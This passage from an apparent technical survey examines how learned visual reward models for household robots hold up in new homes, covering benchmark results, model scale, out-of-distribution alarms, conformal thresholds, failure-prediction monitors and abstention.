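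The variety of rooms may also matter. In early trials, training only on Epic-Kitchens, a collection of first-person videos of people working in kitchens, helped the model score robots, but EgoDex, another first-person collection, did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that Epic-Kitchens helped because its backgrounds are varied and cluttered, but they give no figures.

### New instructions, new laboratories and new homes

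RoboReward and Robometer both tested their models on unfamiliar material, but the material was unfamiliar in different ways. RoboReward's benchmark has 2,831 recordings of 14 kinds of robot. Lee and colleagues separated training from testing by task description, so every test instruction was new. However, each dataset in the test also supplied training recordings, so the robots and laboratories were mostly familiar, and the benchmark tests new instructions more than new rooms.

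RoboReward, GPT-5 and others of the 22 VLMs had errors that varied widely between test sets. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one set of Franka recordings, at 0.395, but its error was 1.491 on a set in which another Franka pushed and turned objects without grasping them. RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error but came eighth on a set that includes making coffee and toast, with an error of 0.890 compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

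RoboReward's two real-robot experiments used new settings. Its rewards produced 64% of the improvement that human rewards did on the toy monkey task and 88% on the drawer task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, produced 7% and 44% on the same tasks. The Gemini model gave the top grade to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to another in which the robot opened the drawer. Training on robot footage therefore did not guarantee useful rewards, though two tasks are a small sample.

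Robometer's six test sets are more like a new home, because the rooms, camera angles and some of the robots did not appear in RBM-1M. The tasks include folding a towel, stirring a pot and putting bread in an oven. Liang and colleagues give the total number of recordings as 976 in one part of the paper and 571 in another. Robometer's average τ_a was 0.14 higher than that of RoboReward 4B, with a margin of about 0.09. In the experiments that trained policies, using Robometer's rewards or the data it selected led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

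These tests provide limited evidence about homes for three reasons. Four of the six sets come from one university, so the six are not independent samples. Each set also has its own robot, camera, room and tasks, so nobody can tell which of these caused a low result. The researchers also did not return to the same scene at different hours or after someone had rearranged it, so the tests don't measure how changes in light or layout affect the scores within a single room.

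A good τ_a also doesn't guarantee that one stopping threshold will work everywhere. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues report an average gap of 0.44 between the final scores of successful and failed attempts on the UTD set, but only 0.19 on the USC Koch set. A threshold that easily separates the two groups on the UTD set has much less room for error on the USC Koch set.

Robometer chose the right video in 97.6% of pairs when the two videos showed different tasks, and in 82.5% when they showed better and worse attempts at one task. The researchers drew half of the different-task training pairs from a single dataset to keep the model from recognising the laboratory instead of the task. Even so, Robometer barely distinguished the two drawers in one cabinet in *CRITICHACK*.

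PRIMO Bench, released with the reward model PRIMO-R1, is designed to test progress estimates when the task and scene change. It has 18,000 samples, including a set with humanoid robots. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, it contains no naturally occurring failures and no labels for lost progress. It can therefore test whether progress estimates stay accurate in a new scene, but not whether a model would wrongly reward a robot that had dropped a cup there.

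### Following the task or following the clock

Liang and colleagues built their own benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around cases in which the usual signs of progress are misleading. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tabletop tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, and the failures in the videos are ones these policies made. Annotators marked, frame by frame, when the robot made progress and when it lost it again, and a program turned these marks into a reference score over time. The score rises when a robot puts a book on a shelf, for example, and falls if the robot then knocks it off.

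Besides recordings with poor camera views, the benchmark has three groups of difficult cases. In the first, the robot makes the right movement without the right effect, for example by wiping a table with an empty gripper. In the second, it uses the wrong object, destination or order. In the third, it makes progress and later loses it.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general VLMs, and one model that chooses between fixed answers. Many of them ranked whole attempts well. The attempt with the highest final score was the most complete in 85% of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, compared with 44% for a random choice. When the researchers kept the top tenth of all attempts by score, all of Robometer's selections and 93% of RoboReward's were fully successful, compared with 47% for a random selection.

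The same models were much worse at detecting setbacks. The benchmark contains 17,381 one-second steps in which the reference score changes, and in 1,702 of them it decreases. RoboReward detected 4% of the decreases, because its five grades are so coarse that its output stayed the same in 73% of the steps. Robometer detected 26%. The second version of Robo-Dopamine's 4-billion-parameter model detected 52%, but only 16% of the decreases it reported matched a decrease in the reference score.

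A model can miss most setbacks and still have an excellent value-order correlation (VOC). Liang and colleagues used a frame counter as a control. It scores only by elapsed time, so its VOC is exactly 1, but its score never drops, so it misses every setback. It also gives every attempt the same final score, which makes its τ_a 0.

| Evaluator | VOC | τ_a | Falls registered | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
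| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 0.37 |
| Flora-Rewarder, 27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 0.25 |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 0.21 |
| PRIMO-R1, 7B | 0.83 | 0.29 | 18% | 0.15 |
| RoboReward, 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 0.07 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 52% | 0.24 |

Robo-Dopamine 2.0 has the lowest VOC in the table but registers the most falls, while RoboReward has a high VOC but barely responds to setbacks. A developer who chose a model by VOC alone could easily pick the wrong one to supervise a robot as it works.

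In one recording, a robot put books back on a shelf, then knocked the whole shelf off the table, so the reference score dropped to zero. The scores of five of the nine plotted models dropped to 0.05 or below. Flora-Rewarder's score stayed near 0.5, and PRIMO-R1's ended higher than it had been before the accident.

A plausible explanation is that Robometer and many similar models learn progress from labels that rise steadily with time. In 131 executions, progress went backwards at some point or the task remained unfinished. In 75% of these, Robometer's scores correlated more closely with time than with the reference, compared with 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The two correlations were usually close, though, so this is weak evidence by itself.

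Wrong placements, which look like progress, were harder for the models to detect than drops. The reference score decreased 54 times after a robot put something in the wrong place. General VLMs detected between 0% and 35% of these decreases, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked the question. Specialised models detected more, but none detected more than half.

The researchers also measured false credit at the end of an attempt, which they defined as a failed attempt whose final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. Among 34 failures from the first two groups of difficult cases, the share falsely credited was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. The 3% is a single case, but the difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. VLAC-Cut did poorly on this measure even though it had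 the best F1 for falls among the specialised models that used one camera.

### Larger models

Larger models usually had smaller errors on RoboReward's benchmark. The table gives the mean absolute errors that Lee and colleagues report for three model series whose sizes are public. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Series | Size and error |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 1.607; 7B: 1.172; 32B: 1.137; 72B: 0.991 |
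| Qwen3-VL | 4B: 1.032; 8B: 0.892; 30B: 0.903 |
| RoboReward | 4B: 0.845; 8B: 0.665 |

If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, so the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model probably did worse than that. Beyond about 8 billion parameters, the error fell little relative to the increase in size. The newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a lower error than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

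Increasing RoboReward from 4 to 8 billion parameters improved its results on its own benchmark but not in new laboratories. On Robometer's six test sets, the larger version had a τ_a of 0.47 and the smaller one 0.50. The extra capacity may have helped with the robots and grading rules of RoboReward's benchmark but not with unfamiliar rooms.

RRM-Bench-1K reports similar results. It tested four series of specialised models in two sizes, and the larger model's Macro-F1 for rises and falls differed from the smaller one's by between −0.007 and +0.027. A new training recipe made a bigger difference. The original Robo-Dopamine scored 0.384 with 3 billion parameters and 0.411 with 8 billion, while version 2.0 scored 0.483 with 4 billion. Version 2.0 added artificial failures and more of each attempt's history, among other changes.

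General VLMs are a partial exception. When the researchers showed them two moments at a time, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, listed from lightest to most capable, had Macro-F1 scores of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60. This is not a clean test of scale, because Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes and they may also differ in training. Still, the result suggests that better general models can judge progress better.

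GPT-5 mini came second in RoboReward's ranking, with an error of 0.691, ahead of the larger GPT-5 at 0.811. This probably isn't evidence against the benefit of size, because the labels may be biased towards GPT-5 mini's answers. Lee and colleagues had used GPT-5 mini to plan the changed instructions and check the labels, and the people who verified the test set saw its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people supplied the grades, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than that of the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

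### The missing comparison

The evidence for large-scale pretraining is strongest for ranking whole attempts and preparing a model for further training. For detecting setbacks and wrong placements, the evidence suggests that the main limit is the labels and the lack of failure examples in the training data. Local data can also matter more than the amount of data. Robometer had already been trained on a million recordings, but in AnyviewMeter's camera tests, fine-tuning it on 420 simulated executions of one task cut its error at familiar angles by about two-thirds.

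No study has taken one reward model, varied only the number of homes in its training data, and measured how much its scores changed with the lighting, so the original question about the lamp remains unanswered. Robometer's six test sets change many conditions at once, and RRM-Bench-1K compares models across recordings without changing the light in any of them. The DiTaR tests changed only the image, but the models they compared were trained on different data.

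Such a study would train the same network on the same number of recordings, with the same share of failures, from 10, 50 or 250 homes. In homes outside all three sets, the researchers would then place a cup on the tray, behind it and on its side, and film each arrangement with the lamp on and off and from two camera heights. If a model learns what to ignore from seeing varied homes, its scores for a fixed arrangement should vary less as the number of training homes grows, while the gap between its scores for right and wrong placements stays at least as wide. At one hour of recording per home, the 250-home set would take 250 hours, less than the 350 hours in DROID.

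## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and unreliable scores

No training set covers every kitchen, so some of a reward model's scores will be wrong, and the robot needs a way to detect these errors while it works. A monitor has to use indirect evidence, because it can't directly check what the reward model estimates, such as whether a cup is on the tray. It computes an alarm score from, for example, how unusual the image is or how much several models disagree, and raises an alarm when that score gets too high. Harmless changes can also raise the alarm score, and some serious errors leave it low. The hardest error to catch is an ordinary-looking wrong object, such as a green cup on the tray when the resident asked for the blue one.

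### Distance from the training images

The simplest alarm score is the distance between a new image's embedding φ(x) and the embeddings of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures it in units of the usual variation:

d(x) = √[ (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ) ],

where μ is the average training embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. The nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance to the k most similar training images:

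d_k(x) = (1/k) · Σ_{i ∈ N_k(x)} ‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖.

Suppose one number in the embedding tracks brightness and another tracks the colour of the cup. The laboratory's lamps never changed, so brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.5 in the training videos, but the cups came in many colours, so colour has a standard deviation of 2. In a home, an unfamiliar lamp moves the brightness number by 2, which is a Mahalanobis distance of 4. The wrong cup, which is green, also moves the colour number by 2, but this is a distance of only 1. An alarm level of 3 would therefore flag the harmless lamp and miss the wrong cup. The nearest-neighbour distance has the same weakness, because it is close to zero if any training image shows a green cup on a tray. Adding more kinds of cups to the training data makes the wrong cup even harder to detect.

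Distance is also less informative on new tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for robot policies, includes a test of distance measures on a real arm. The researchers stored a policy's internal features from successful and failed attempts, then checked whether new features were closer to the successes or the failures. The AUROC for nearest neighbours was 0.80 on tasks with stored attempts and 0.60 on new tasks. For the Mahalanobis distance, it fell from 0.76 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

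### Disagreement and spread

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same purpose from different random starts or different samples of the data. If M models give the scores R₁ to R_M, with average R̄, their disagreement is

σ = √[ (1/M) · Σ_m (R_m − R̄)² ].

The models in an ensemble tend to give similar scores to inputs that their training data covers well and different scores to other inputs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of language models, uses disagreement among three reward models as a sign that an input is out of distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the value of actions on which the ensemble disagrees. Neither study tested a visual reward model on a robot.

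Suppose three models see the correct cup on a tray with an unfamiliar patterned tablecloth and return 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55. The average is 0.80, high enough for the robot to stop correctly, but the standard deviation σ is 0.18, so an alarm set at 0.1 interrupts it. For the green cup, which is the wrong one, the models return 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68. The average of 0.70 is too high, but σ is only 0.02, so no alarm sounds. Subtracting σ from the average gives the wrong cup a higher score (0.68) than the correct one (0.62).

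Ensemble members trained on the same data are likely to share its gaps. Even models from different developers can share a weakness. In the drawer experiments, training with either Robometer or RoboReward-8B made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, so comparing their scores might not have revealed the error.

A single model can also indicate uncertainty by returning a distribution over progress values instead of one number. The survey by Liang and colleagues lists one such model, WARP-RM. Krack and colleagues give their Rewarding DINO model a probabilistic interpretation, so that its output can show lower confidence when something blocks the view. RoboReward could also indicate uncertainty without retraining, because it assigns a probability to each of its five grades.

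If a box briefly hides the cup during a normal delivery, the model might assign 50% probability to a progress score of 0.4 and 50% to 0.9. The standard deviation is then 0.25, which may trigger an alarm although nothing is wrong. For the green cup, the model might assign 90% to 0.9 and 10% to 0.8, giving a standard deviation of only 0.03. The standard deviation measures how widely the model's predictions are spread, so it stays small when the model overlooks colour.

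The spread of a policy's own outputs has predicted failure poorly. In *SAFE*'s real-arm tests, four measures based on the policy's action probabilities had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.54 on new tasks.

### Matching a reference demonstration

RARM, the model that finds a robot's place in one successful demonstration, withholds reward when the match is weak. Yang and colleagues divide the demonstration into short clips r_1 to r_M. If g(c, r) is the similarity between the robot's latest clip c and a reference clip r, the best match is the clip j with the highest g(c, r_j). The threshold for accepting it comes from comparing the demonstration with itself:

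m_j = max_k g(r_j, r_k), δ_j = m_j − 0.5.

Each clip has its own threshold because distinctive movements produce higher similarities than slow, uneventful ones. For example, a match needs at least 2.5 if the clip of the cup being lifted has m = 3.0, but only 1.1 if the clip of a slow approach has m = 1.6. If the similarity is below the threshold, progress stays where it was and the robot receives no reward.

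Yang and colleagues tested this confidence gate on one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. To compare several models, they gave a reward of 1 each time a model's progress estimate reached a new maximum. With RARM, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one. With VIP, Robo-Dopamine, Robometer and GVL, it received 0.82 to 0.97 times as much. When the gate was removed from RARM, the failed attempt received about 1.89 times as much reward as the successful one. The gate clearly mattered for this pair, but one pair isn't enough to tell how often it works. On two simulated tasks, either removing the gate or making it too strict led to worse policies.

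If a robot picks up the cup by its handle when the demonstration shows a grasp around the rim, its behavior may not match any clip well. The gate then withholds reward even though the method is valid. Yang and colleagues say that covering different ways of doing a task remains an open problem. The policy also receives a reward of 0 both when the gate withholds reward and when the robot makes no progress, so the reward doesn't distinguish the two cases.

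The green cup is likely to pass the gate. In another simulated test, Yang and colleagues used a reference video in which the object had a different colour, shape and texture from the one the robot handled. Training worked about as well as with an ordinary reference. This tolerance is useful when a household buys new cups, but it also means the gate doesn't reliably check which cup the robot is holding.

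### Setting the alarm level

Any alarm signal needs a threshold above which the robot asks for help. A conformal threshold is calculated from past scores. Let S_1 to S_n be the alarm scores from n normal tasks, and let S be the score of the next normal task. Assume all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, S is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking.

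Let S_(k) be the k-th smallest past score. S exceeds it only if S takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

P(S > S_(k)) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

To keep this probability at or below a chosen rate a, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − a). The smallest whole number that meets this condition is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 past scores and a = 0.05, k is 95. The alarm goes off when a new score exceeds the 95th smallest, which happens for 5 of the 100 possible places, or 5% of normal tasks.

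The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few recordings. With 20 past scores, the formula sets the threshold at the highest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. The ordinary 95th percentile would set it at the 19th score, which gives a rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses this uncorrected percentile and describes its alarm rate as approximate for that reason. With fewer than 19 past scores, none is high enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

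A robot calculates an alarm score many times during each attempt at a task. If each of 50 independent scores had a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, 92% of normal attempts would have at least one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple solution, using only the highest score from each attempt. The 5% then applies to the whole attempt, and n is the number of attempts.

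In a care facility where a robot completes 200 normal tasks a day, a 5% false alarm rate means up to about 10 false alarms a day on average. If the robot fails another 10 tasks and the monitor catches six, only six of the 16 alarms are real. To reduce false alarms to one a day, an engineer would need to lower the rate to 0.5% (a = 0.005), which requires at least 199 past scores. This would raise the alarm threshold, so the monitor would miss more failures.

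The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 99 scores an engineer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate will typically be between 3% and 7%, or 6 to 14 false alarms a day. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a stricter rule that keeps the rate within its limit for a chosen share of calibration sets. To be 90% sure of staying below 5%, an engineer with 99 scores would have to use the highest one instead of the 95th.

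Conformal thresholds limit the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. For example, a monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of tasks would meet a 5% limit on false alarms.

### Why a new home breaks the guarantee

Suppose the 99 scores come from a laboratory and the threshold is 0.60. In a new home, a bright window adds 0.2 to every alarm score, so a normal task that would have scored just over 0.40 in the laboratory now raises an alarm. If 30% of the laboratory scores were above 0.40, the robot raises about 60 false alarms a day instead of 10. The false alarms increase because the new scores are no longer exchangeable with the laboratory scores, even though the threshold was calculated correctly.

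A drop in scores is harder to notice than a rise. If normal scores are 0.2 lower in the new home, false alarms almost stop and the monitor seems to be working well. But a failure that would have scored 0.70 now scores 0.50, so the monitor misses it.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a theorem that bounds the false-alarm rate when the data change. Let ρ be the total-variation distance between the old and new data distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. The rate is then at most a + ρ. In the example with the bright window, the rate rises from 5% to 30%, so ρ is at least 0.25. An engineer who has no recordings from a home can't calculate its ρ in advance.

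The calibration scores could instead come from one task in each of 99 randomly chosen homes. The score for a task in another randomly chosen home would then be exchangeable with them, and the guarantee would hold on average over homes. However, the false-alarm rate could average 5% across homes while being 1% in 90% of them and 41% in the other 10%. Each household in that 10% would get about 82 false alarms in every 200 normal tasks.

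An old threshold may stop working even in a familiar home. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, wear and sensor drift among the reasons. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to attempts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration attempts. Retraining a robot's policy with a reward model changes its behaviour, so the old threshold loses this guarantee even if the home stays the same.

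### Monitors that predict policy failure

The best-tested monitors predict whether the policy will fail. They use the policy's internal features, which may show trouble before it is visible in the scene. The detector from *SAFE* feeds the features e_τ from the policy's last layer into a small network g. In one version, the failure score at time t is

s_t = Σ_{τ ≤ t} sigmoid(g(e_τ)),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network learns from attempts that people have labelled as successful or failed. The score can only rise, so an early fumble stays in the total even if the robot recovers. A conformal threshold that changes over time allows for the normal rise.

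Tests of SAFE on a real arm covered 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures recorded for each. In repeated trials, three tasks chosen at random were left out of training. SAFE's AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on the omitted ones, where the best distance measure was only slightly lower at 0.60. In simulation, SAFE reached 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

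With a permitted false-alarm rate of 15%, SAFE flagged 40% of one policy's simulated failures after only one time step. But false alarms on new tasks exceeded the chosen rate in three of five benchmarks. The thresholds were set using familiar tasks, so a new home would cause the same problem.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed. It first measures how often the successful demonstrations contain a situation like the current one. To do this, it assigns each moment in the demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the list from the policy's features. If a situation occurs n times, the best prediction is the average of its n lists. As n grows, the +1s and −1s increasingly cancel out, and the average squared value of the entries is expected to be 1/n. This is 1 for a situation that occurred once and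 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times, so a large value means the situation is rare.

The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not afterwards. VLAConf combines the values so far into one number u and converts it into a probability of success:

p = 1/(1 + e^(αu − β)).

The two constants, α and β, come from attempts with known outcomes. In simulation with the policy π₀.₅, VLAConf's AUROC for detecting failures was 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a simple linear classifier. Huang and colleagues then let a stronger policy take over briefly in the 10% of attempts that looked riskiest. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when they chose attempts at random. They chose the riskiest attempts after seeing complete recordings, so a robot could not have made the same choices during the attempts.

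The results on a real robot arm were weaker. Huang and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. The last column of the table shows the score from always predicting the task's actual success rate.

| Real task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
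| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Toy duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant prediction has an unfair advantage because it uses the success rate, which nobody knows in advance. But it can't distinguish one attempt from another, and VLAConf did no better than this prediction on any task. The real-arm results therefore don't show that VLAConf could pick out individual failures.

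In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) used an even simpler monitor. They recorded the internal activity of OpenVLA, an openly available policy, on five simulated tasks, then trained a linear classifier to recognise the last 15 to 20 steps before a failure. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. In the failed attempts with the rectangle, the classifier recognised the steps shortly before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. When the researchers shifted the image instead, without retraining the classifier, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

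Despite its high AUROC, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with unaltered images when the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from individual steps. At 200 tasks a day, that would be 664 warnings. Some warnings may have been justified, since the policy often failed with unaltered images too. The AUROC of 0.972 is also probably inflated, because the training and test attempts began from the same positions. New attempts in a familiar simulator would be a harder test, and attempts in a real kitchen would be harder still.

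A policy can also learn to give more reliable confidence scores for its own actions. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) trained OpenVLA to be less confident in failed attempts than in successful ones. The AUROC for detecting failures rose from 0.45 to 0.73, but task success fell from 58% to 55%. Monitors that use a policy's internal features have a further drawback in homes because, as Liang and colleagues note in their survey, engineers must refit them for every policy.

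### Policy failure and reward error

A correct prediction of policy failure doesn't show that the reward is wrong, and a successful attempt can still receive a bad score.

| Event | Did the policy fail? | Is the score wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The blue cup falls on the floor and scores 0.05 | yes | no |
| The blue cup is on the tray in front of a bright window and scores 0.40 | no | yes |
| The green cup is on the tray and scores 0.70 | yes | yes |

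A perfect policy monitor would raise an alarm in the first case, when the reward model is working properly, and stay silent in the second, when it isn't. An alarm would be useful in the third case, but a real monitor may miss the failure. If the policy confuses the cups, its internal features can look the same as in a successful delivery. SAFE could learn to recognise such failures if its training data included enough correctly labelled examples. Mahato and Ren studied some wrong-object failures, but their AUROC covers all types of failure together.

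A reward model's own low scores can be used as a failure alarm, as Liang and colleagues have done with Robometer, but they don't solve the wrong-object problem either. When Luo and colleagues combined attempts from before and after training with their second starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 for all failures but only 0.372 for wrong-object failures. Because 0.372 is below 0.5, a low-score alarm would tend to flag successes before it flagged attempts on the wrong drawer.

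### Recalibrating after a change

The most direct way to adapt to a new home is to collect new calibration scores there. A robot that does 200 tasks a day can complete 99 in about half a day. Someone has to confirm that those tasks went normally, or the failures common in that home will raise the threshold and become harder to detect. Frequent recalibration has a similar risk when conditions change gradually. If grease slowly builds up on the lens, each new threshold will allow slightly worse images than the last.

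VLAConf performed well in simulated tests with changed lighting, cameras and layouts, but only after Huang and colleagues refitted α and β for each test collection using attempts with known outcomes. This shows that a small amount of labelled data can help after a shift, but a robot on its first day in a home wouldn't have that data. Even after the refit, VLAConf with π₀.₅ appeared overconfident in a few failures when the lighting or the meaning of the task changed.

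In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare SAFE's detector for changed conditions by also training and calibrating it on attempts where the policy is run with added distractors, clutter or reworded instructions. The table shows F1 for detecting failures under further changes, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%. The second column shows the F1 of a monitor that raises an alarm on every attempt.

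| Setting | Always alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, π₀ | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulator, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real arm, π₀ | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π₀-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, but on the real arm with π₀, raising an alarm on every attempt still gave a higher F1 than either method. Constant alarms score well on F1 when most attempts fail, though no household would accept them. Even so, SAFECAST's F1 of 0.54 is low. The real-arm calibration set for π₀ had only 23 successful attempts, including the altered ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes, so an untested kind of clutter could still cause too many false alarms.

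Robust conformal prediction keeps its guarantee under changed conditions by assuming the change is limited. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes thresholds that remain valid for every new distribution within a chosen distance r of the old one. A larger r covers more homes but raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more failures. If a new home's distribution is further than r from the old one, the guarantee no longer applies.

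### Monitoring the reward model itself

Few studies test a monitor on errors in a visual reward model. RARM's gate is one example, and *Robo-Dopamine* describes another. Its reward model makes a forward progress estimate Φ_F, measured from the start of the task, and a backward estimate Φ_B, measured from the goal. The two tend to diverge in unfamiliar situations. The relative gap is

Δ = |Φ_B − Φ_F| / (Φ̄ + ε),

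where Φ̄ is their average and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, a cautious update rule limits the effect of inconsistent estimates, so that the policy can't easily exploit them.

If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, Δ is about 0.91. Early in a task, harmless differences can produce a similarly large Δ. Estimates of 0.02 and 0.06 differ by only 0.04, but Δ is about 1. If the model doesn't detect the colour of the green cup on the tray in either comparison, both estimates may be 0.9, and Δ is then 0.

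An engineer could also apply conformal prediction directly to the reward error. A person grades 99 attempts, and the engineer calculates the difference between each grade and the model's score. If the 95th smallest difference is 0.25, the correct score for a new attempt that is exchangeable with those 99 will be within 0.25 of the model's score at least 95% of the time.

This guarantee covers reward error, not policy failure, and it doesn't identify which scores are wrong. Suppose the robot delivers the wrong cup in 3% of attempts, and each of those scores is too high by 0.6. All of these errors can fall within the 5% of attempts on which the interval is allowed to be wrong. If the engineer trains the policy on the reward model's scores, wrong deliveries may become more common, as they did in the drawer experiments. Once they make up 20% of attempts, the interval is wrong at least 20% of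 the time, even though the home, the camera and the reward model haven't changed.

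## Checking scores with other cameras, repeated tests and people

Most of the alarm signals described so far come from the same image as the score, so they can't add information that is missing from it. If a cereal box hides the tray, the robot needs another source of evidence or a way to report that it has none.

### When the camera doesn't show the task

In RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues found that 715 of the 1,117 videos showed enough to judge the task, 374 showed part of what was needed and 28 showed too little. For 347 of the poor views, they compared the models' scores with their scores for a good view of the same execution.

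Of 26 models, 24 had a lower macro-F1 for telling rises from falls in the poor views. The drop was at least 0.04 for 15 of them, including Robometer, and 0.129 for RynnValue-8B. In one successful attempt, the wrist camera did not show the robot putting the object in place, and most models gave a much lower final score from that view than from the front camera. An engineer who filtered recordings by these scores could throw away a successful attempt.

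Models also indicate progress that isn't visible in the video. Twenty-two of the videos showed none of the task. The researchers gave seven general VLMs pairs of moments from these videos and asked whether progress had risen or fallen. Six of the seven output "risen" for 55% to 99% of the steps. Progress rises in about nine steps out of ten across the benchmark, so "risen" is a good guess even when the video shows no evidence for it.

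When the same VLMs received the whole video in order, their progress scores hardly changed. This is more sensible, although the benchmark counts it as wrong because the robot was making progress off camera. But a score that stays at 0.4 could mean that the robot is stuck or that the camera is pointing at a wall, and none of the models has a separate output for the second case.

Other cameras can supply the missing evidence if the model can combine their views. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine and another reward model, SOLE-R1, have separate inputs for different cameras. On executions filmed by three cameras, the extra views raised Robo-Dopamine's Macro-F1 by 0.072 to 0.101 and SOLE-R1's by 0.048. Even with a poor view as the main input, all five models did better with the extra cameras than with a good view alone. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain may be artificial, because the single-camera test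 repeated one image across inputs designed for three views. Flora-Rewarder, which receives all the views tiled into one picture, did not improve.

The choice of main camera also affects the result. Liang and colleagues swapped the main camera on 18 clips and, for comparison, reran the models on identical input. For all seven models, the share of steps with the same predicted direction was 10 to 49 percentage points lower after a swap than after a rerun. An engineer should therefore choose the main camera before setting any thresholds, and reset them if the camera changes.

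### Letting the model abstain

Whether a robot should ask for help depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the cup is on the tray, A the cost of accepting a failure, R the cost of rejecting a success and Q the cost of asking someone. Accepting costs (1 − p)·A on average and rejecting costs p·R, so asking is cheapest when

Q/R < p < 1 − Q/A.

Suppose a false acceptance wastes ten minutes, because a thirsty resident has to call a carer, a false rejection wastes two minutes, and asking a question takes one. The robot should then ask whenever p, the estimated probability that the task succeeded, is between 0.5 and 0.9. This works only if p reflects the evidence. If the model returns 0.95 while a box hides the tray, the robot won't ask, so the model needs a separate output for abstaining.

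The closest existing output is the "unanswerable" response in *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small VLM to compare one image with a demonstration of the task. The model finds the nearest step in the demonstration, estimates whether the image comes before or after it, and returns a percentage. It should return "N/A" if the image and demonstration don't match. The researchers created unanswerable examples by altering one or the other so that they contradicted each other.

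If a carer's back hides the tray, the rest of the kitchen may still match the demonstration, and this training does little to teach the model to return "N/A" in that case. The model can also return "N/A" when the evidence is visible. It wrongly rejected 0.1% of answerable images when the image and demonstration came from the same camera, and 11.7% when they came from different cameras. A bumped camera could therefore make the model return "N/A" often, even with the cup in plain view.

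General VLMs are poor at abstaining too, especially when the question is ambiguous. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 questions about homes that a robot should decline to answer. In one, a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, but the robot has never been in the bathroom. People declined 91% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 43%. Gemini declined 86% of the questions about unavailable information but only 4% of those that could refer to several objects.

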